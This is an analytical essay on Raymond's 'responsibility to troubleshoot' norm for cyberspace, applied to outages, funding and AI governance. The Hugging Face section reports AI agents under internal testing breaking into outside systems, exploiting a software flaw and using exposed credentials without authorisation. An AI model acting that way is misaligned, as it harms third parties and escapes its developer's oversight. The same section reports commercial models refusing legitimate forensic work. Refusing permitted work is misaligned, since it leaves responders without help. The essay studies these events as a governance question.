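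Response teams also need protection while they work. Under the 2015 norms, states should not harm one another's authorised teams or use their own teams for malicious activity abroad. Raymond thought this might be the start of a protected status under international law. Herpig considers most UN norms too vague to guide an operator, but counts the rule against harming response teams among the more usable ones.

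That rule does not stop teams from being cut off from each other. In September 2019 FIRST suspended the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, because new US export restrictions made it legally risky to share unpublished technical information with the company. In March 2022, a month after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, FIRST suspended its Russian and Belarusian members.

FIRST may have had little choice about Huawei, since it is registered in the US and has to obey US law. But an association in that position cannot promise to serve everyone, and neither could a clearinghouse it ran. A bad route from a Russian provider can spread as far as one from anywhere else, and the engineers trying to stop it would have lost one of the trusted channels for reaching their Russian counterparts, though they could still telephone. The suspensions also add to the innocent reasons for refusing help, because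 a company that turns away a sanctioned firm may simply be following its lawyers' advice.

In the Temple Law School interview, Hollis suggested that a federation of assistance organisations, modelled on the Red Cross, might cope better. Local groups would handle small crises and call in national or foreign groups for larger ones. The law would protect the federation much as it protects Red Cross staff, and victims could trust that helpers would not pass their data to the police or intelligence agencies. He left open whether a helper whose repair failed should be immune from lawsuits. Sanctions would still be an obstacle unless governments exempted this kind of help.

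### Who pays

Raymond's argument about money starts from Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL, the free software that many websites used to encrypt their connections. OpenSSL let one computer check that another was still connected by sending it a short message and asking for the same message back. The software did not verify that the message was as long as the sender claimed. An attacker could send a few bytes, claim to have sent thousands, and receive whatever was stored next to those bytes in the server's memory, which might include passwords or encryption keys. The project that maintained OpenSSL had been getting about $2,000 a year in donations.

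Large technology firms agreed to fund the work only after the flaw became public. Raymond treats this as a market failure, since everyone relied on the software but each user could leave others to pay for it. Governments, he adds, were among its most important users. In June 2015 the White House ordered all public federal websites to use encrypted connections, and he asks why the public should not help pay for the encryption. He wants both private and public money, with public funding for some key functions, and arm's-length arrangements to prevent any company or government from steering the work for its own ends.

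Heartbleed is a strong argument for paying people to maintain shared software, but it is less relevant to a duty to troubleshoot. The serious failure was that nobody noticed the flaw for two years. The developers released a corrected version the day the flaw became public, but getting everyone to install it took longer.

An episode in 2025 exposed a different risk of public funding. The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures catalogue (CVE) gives each publicly known software flaw its own number, so that companies and response teams know they are discussing the same flaw. MITRE, an American non-profit, runs it with US government money. On 15 April 2025 MITRE warned that its contract would expire the next day. The US cybersecurity agency extended the contract for eleven months at the last moment, and several CVE board members announced a new foundation to end the catalogue's dependence on a single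 government.

Raymond worried mainly that funders would gain too much influence, but the danger to CVE was that its only large funder might leave. Arm's-length rules don't reduce that risk. His preference for several kinds of funding would help, as long as the funders commit for years at a time and do not all face the same budget pressures.

### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers' Windows computers, which crashed and often could not restart. Microsoft estimated that the update affected 8.5 million machines. Airlines grounded flights and hospitals postponed treatment. The damage was unintentional and crossed borders within minutes, so the outage is a good test of what Raymond's norm would add.

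CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, which protected computers that had not yet received it. To repair most of the computers that had already crashed, someone had to start them in a recovery mode and delete a file, often one machine at a time. CrowdStrike published instructions and Microsoft released a tool to speed up the work, but customers' technicians did most of it. CrowdStrike reported that about 99 percent of its Windows sensors were back online by 29 July.

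A norm of troubleshooting would probably have changed little. CrowdStrike and Microsoft already had enough reason to help, because they wanted to keep their customers and avoid lawsuits. The repair was slow because it needed so many people. A clearinghouse might have helped by finding technicians for small organisations that had none. Better testing, or sending the update to a few customers first, would have helped far more, because the main failure, as with YouTube in 2008, was in prevention.

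It is also unclear whether the norm would have applied. Networks kept exchanging traffic, so interoperability did not suffer. Raymond does not define the "stability" of cyberspace, and the outage threatened it only if the term covers the computers at the edge of the network as well as the network itself. A reading that broad would include nearly every large software failure, which would make the lack of a severity threshold a more serious problem.

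The outage also led to a dispute over an offer of help. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and said it would seek damages from CrowdStrike and Microsoft. Microsoft's lawyers replied that Delta had repeatedly turned down free assistance. Even if that is true, it would not show that Delta welcomed the damage. Delta may have distrusted the helpers or thought it could manage better alone. Raymond's suggestion that a refusal may be evidence of bad faith needs an exception for victims, at least where they bear most of the harm themselves. Delta might not qualify for that exception, because its passengers could argue that much of the harm fell on them.

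### Reception and Raymond's later work

Other scholars seem to have made little use of the proposal. A 2018 collection on cybersecurity reprinted the article, but the term has not caught on as "responsibility to protect" did. Eggenschwiler (2017), in *Accountability challenges confronting cyberspace governance*, writes on a similar subject and cites an earlier article by Raymond and Laura DeNardis, but not this one. She describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many organisations contribute to an outcome that each can blame the others. She proposes holding them accountable collectively, but on specific and manageable issues, with clear standards and independent reviewers such as ombudsmen. The responsibility to troubleshoot is also collective, but it doesn't include such standards or reviewers.

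Herpig does not mention the proposal either, though he lists 19 existing frameworks for conduct in cyberspace. His own framework identifies seven signs that a state's operation has become irresponsible, such as causing injury or losing control of malicious code. The responses he recommends include stronger defences, public attribution, indictments and sanctions. He has no equivalent of a shared duty of repair, even for code that has escaped its makers' control, where the makers' help might be especially useful. The two omissions suggest that researchers can discuss responsibility in cyberspace at length without feeling they need Raymond's idea, though they are thin evidence about a whole field.

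Since 2016, Raymond has become more concerned about who writes the rules. That year he thought the expert group's report showed that major governments might be receptive to some of his plan. *Authoritarian Multilateralism in the Global Cyber Regime Complex*, a 2024 article he wrote with Justin Sherman, is about how authoritarian states use multilateral diplomacy to make rules for cyberspace. The two had already criticised a Russian-backed UN resolution on cybercrime in 2019, and in 2024 they called the resulting treaty a warning for the future of the Internet.

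The same worry applies to his own proposal. A government that regards dissent as a threat could argue that "stability" includes political stability, so companies acting in good faith must help it remove posts or identify the people who wrote them. Raymond's wording does not support that reading, but states would renegotiate the text in a forum where any one of them can block consensus. The companion norm on privacy, which still has no agreed content, would then be an essential safeguard.

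## Whether the argument carries over to AI governance

Raymond's 2016 article does not discuss AI governance. On 4 December 2023, he and Roxana Radu of Oxford University spoke in Geneva at a public event on the contest over global AI rules. According to the organisers' account, the Geneva Graduate Institute's *Decoding AI Governance* (2023), many kinds of actors came together to manage the Internet's resources and technical standards, whereas those in AI follow disparate rules and are more interested in ethics than in governance. The account does not mention the responsibility to troubleshoot, and no one, including Raymond, appears to have applied it to AI since. Any such application is therefore an inference from what he wrote about the Internet.

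Raymond's argument depends on two conditions. There must be many rule-makers with no one above them, and they must share something through which one rule-maker's decision can damage service for the others. AI governance clearly meets the first condition but only partly meets the second.

### Many rule-makers

In the spring of 2023, OpenAI's founders proposed a single international agency for very powerful AI, modelled on the one for nuclear energy. The Carnegie Endowment's *Envisioning a Global Regime Complex to Govern Artificial Intelligence* (2024) instead predicted a regime complex, in which no institution would have authority over the rest. Governments could then choose different partners for different issues and make progress without treaties. The paper also warned of gaps, duplication and governments choosing whichever forum suited them best, and it called cyberspace a cautionary tale.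 The four main functions it gave the regime complex were building scientific understanding, setting standards, sharing AI's benefits and promoting collective security, and they did not include repairing unintended damage.

The prediction has held up well, since AI governance is spread across several bodies, none of which can overrule another. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes a few weeks in which G7 leaders met AI executives in France, all 193 UN members joined the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, and 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a China-backed World AI Cooperation Organization. Over the same period, the United States enlarged Pax Silica, its own initiative on chip and AI supply chains, to 24 signatories.

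Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, describes three competing models of regulation: market-led in the United States, state-led in China and rights-based in the EU. Tran also argues that governments cannot reach a stable agreement on what counts as safe or trustworthy AI because even developers only partly understand their most advanced systems. This source of disagreement has no close counterpart in Internet routing.

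### What there is to keep working

People repairing the Internet have a clear goal. In 2008 Pakistan's government and YouTube disagreed about whether Pakistanis should be able to watch the site, but any engineer could check whether traffic from other countries was reaching YouTube again.

AI has no common core of this kind. Companies run separate models, and one can fail without stopping the rest. But many firms build products on models from the same few developers, use the same software libraries and download from the same repositories. A faulty update to a popular model could break many products at once, much as CrowdStrike's update crashed its customers' computers. The case for a shared duty rests on this dependence, so it is stronger for a repository that thousands of developers use than for a chatbot that serves only its own customers.

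The duty applies unchanged when AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with little human direction) disrupt networks, because Raymond's trigger does not depend on the cause of the disruption. If an agent managing a provider's routers announced a false route, other operators would see what they saw in 2008, and the provider and its upstream carrier would have the same duty to fix it. Raymond's presumption that a disruption is accidental may suit agents even better than it suits people, since an agent can do damage that its owner neither ordered nor noticed.

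The duty is much less suited to complaints about what a model writes. The Carnegie paper notes that China's 2023 rules on generative AI restrict content related to the "subversion of state power". A regulator in Beijing might call a foreign chatbot faulty for criticising the Communist Party, while its developer would say it was working properly. Raymond could avoid such disputes because Pakistan could keep its ban and still help repair the damage abroad. When a complaint is only about content, as it often is with a chatbot's answer, there is no separate damage to repair, and a duty to troubleshoot should not apply.

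Repair also works differently for AI systems. PCCW could end the YouTube outage without Pakistan Telecom's agreement. Outsiders can sometimes contain an AI system in the same way, for example by revoking its passwords or shutting down the servers it uses. But they cannot correct a closed model, because only its developer has the weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it behaves. Anyone can download an open-weight model and alter their own copy, but nobody can recall the copies other people have.

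For closed models, most of the duty would fall on one company, and ordinary liability law might enforce it better than a shared norm would. If Tran is right about how little developers understand their models, even that company might not know how to correct the fault and might have to withdraw the model instead.

### The Hugging Face incident

From 9 to 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. The response is a useful test of Raymond's "responsibility to troubleshoot" because no one at OpenAI had ordered the attack and several other companies became involved.

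Hugging Face noticed the intrusion first, with the help of AI software that screens its security alerts. It stopped the intrusion, hired outside forensic specialists and reported the matter to law enforcement. When it published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, it still did not know which model had driven the attack. OpenAI (2026) acknowledged on 21 July that its models were responsible, and said that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally. Citing Reuters, Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that OpenAI staff saw the first signs on the weekend of 18 and 19 July. The two accounts are compatible only if OpenAI discovered the activity several days after the attack had ended.

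The delay reveals a gap in Raymond's proposal. OpenAI had not noticed the problem, and Hugging Face could not ask it for help without knowing whose agents they were. A duty that starts when the responsible party receives notice might work for routing faults, but it would have achieved nothing here because the attack was over before anyone could have sent the notice. For AI agents, a duty to help needs to come with a duty to monitor one's own agents, and probably with a way for victims to trace an agent to its owner. OpenAI could then have stopped the agents at the source, as PCCW eventually did with the false route.

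Hugging Face also had trouble getting help from other AI companies' products. It first tried to analyse a log of more than 17,000 actions by the attackers with commercial AI models, which Forlini identifies as Anthropic's Opus and Fable. The models' safeguards blocked much of the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own machines.

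This is the part of the episode closest to what Raymond feared from nested clubs. A company's sensible rule for its own users obstructed a repair somewhere else. No one meant to obstruct it, since an automatic filter had made the refusal. A norm of troubleshooting could help by prompting AI companies to arrange access for verified responders before an emergency. OpenAI already had a similar scheme, Trusted Access for Cyber, but added Hugging Face only after the attack.

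OpenAI also joined the investigation and contributed to Hugging Face's post-mortem. It deactivated the unreleased model that had taken part, encrypted it and restricted researchers' access. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, agreed to assess the models' behaviour and publish their findings. Like CrowdStrike in 2024, OpenAI had strong commercial and legal reasons to cooperate, so its cooperation is weak evidence that a norm would have changed anything. A developer that expected never to be identified would have been a harder test of such a norm.

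The agents had also affected other companies. They had exploited a flaw in JFrog's software, which OpenAI reported and JFrog fixed. They had also used exposed passwords or keys to enter four accounts on four other online services. On 28 July, 15 days after the attack ended, OpenAI said that it was still notifying the owners of affected services. Hugging Face corrected its account of the attack to make clear that the agents had compromised only an unsecured program that a customer was running on Modal's cloud, not Modal itself.

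On Raymond's principles, these companies and the account holders were all entitled to a prompt warning with enough detail to look for damage. In its statement, OpenAI promised to notify only the services. Hugging Face advised all its users to replace their access keys and promised to contact any whose data the intruders had reached.

The companion norm, responsibility while troubleshooting, was followed more closely, partly by luck. Hugging Face had turned to the open model because the commercial ones refused. It ran the analysis on its own machines, so the stolen credentials in the log never left the company, which it described as a second benefit.

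It is still doubtful that the duty would have applied. Networks kept exchanging traffic, and Hugging Face found no evidence of tampering with its public models. If the agents had altered those models, the damage could have spread to everyone who downloaded them, and the threat to "stability" would have been much clearer.

### Promises to report and promises to help

Governments and companies have made several commitments about AI incidents, but most of them concern sharing information about what went wrong. Raymond's duty would also require both the sender and the recipient of a report to act on the problem.

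| Commitment | Who takes part | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility to troubleshoot | All relevant actors | Threats to stability or interoperability | Help with the repair in good faith |
| US-China channel | Two governments | AI incidents, undefined | Communicate |
| Paris Call | Six countries and ten companies | Serious incidents | Share alerts |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models and providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents, as the Act defines them | Report to authorities; high-risk providers must also investigate and correct |

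The United States and China announced their incident channel after Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington in September 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* that the White House fact sheet does not define an incident. Berkowitz (2026) adds in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear what each side would have to tell the other. The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), confirms the agreement in one sentence and gives no further details.

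By mid-November US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that each government should be able to alert the other quickly when one of its models was involved in a serious incident. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement about who would staff the alert channel or what would happen after an alert. These gaps matter because, according to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, support from leaders produces "a channel rather than a process" if no agencies can define thresholds and authorise follow-up.

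Even a basic communication channel could serve one of Raymond's purposes. If the agents had attacked a Chinese platform, an early American warning might have kept the Chinese government from treating an accident as a hostile act. Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, cites the Hugging Face incident as a reason for sustained communication between the two countries. But the US government can pass on only what it knows, and OpenAI itself apparently knew nothing for several days.

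The channel is also unlikely to lead to a wider duty soon. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that dialogue with other countries "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November 2026, has a mix of participants closer to the one Raymond wanted. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) lists France and Canada among the countries that signed, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft among the companies. The signatories promise to share alerts about serious incidents but set no deadlines. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, which fits Hollis's doubts about voluntary norms.

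The EU's AI Act is binding. As adopted in 2024, its Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents, and possible corrective measures, without undue delay. Article 73 covers high-risk systems, such as those employers use to screen job applicants. Their providers must normally report a serious incident within 15 days, then investigate it and take corrective action. This is a duty of repair, but it covers only the provider's own system and doesn't oblige bystanders to help, even if they could. Tanner and colleagues report that the EU has since deferred the Act's high-risk obligations by 16 months, so Article 73 will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

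Rules of this kind can also miss accidents that happen during testing. The EU Act generally exempts models that a company uses only for research or prototyping before release. The more capable of the two OpenAI models in the Hugging Face case was an internal prototype, though the other, GPT-5.6 Sol, went on sale that month. The AI Kill Switch Act, a US bill introduced on 23 July, has a similar gap, even though it cites the incident as an example of the danger. According to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, the bill would require developers to report only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". OpenAI's agents were taking a structured test when they attacked. Raymond's duty has no exception for testing, because it depends on the damage, regardless of what the developer was doing at the time.

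These commitments also include few safeguards like Raymond's. None appear in public statements about the US-China channel. Tran points out that Article 78 of the EU Act limits what companies must disclose and lets them invoke trade secrets. These provisions protect developers but not the people whose data helpers might see.

An American initiative comes closer to organised repair. Tanner and colleagues describe an executive order of 2 June 2026 that directs the Treasury to set up an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. It would coordinate voluntary work by companies and operators of critical infrastructure to find and patch software flaws. Raymond's proposed clearinghouse would have been global and would also have found helpers for victims during an incident.

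A global version would need a host that both the United States and China trusted. Tran argues that countries such as Singapore, South Korea and India can mediate between rival systems of AI rules by certifying and auditing on terms that both sides accept. They might vouch for emergency helpers in the same way. However, Tran's cases concern regulation and diplomacy, where a delay of several days does much less harm than during an attack.
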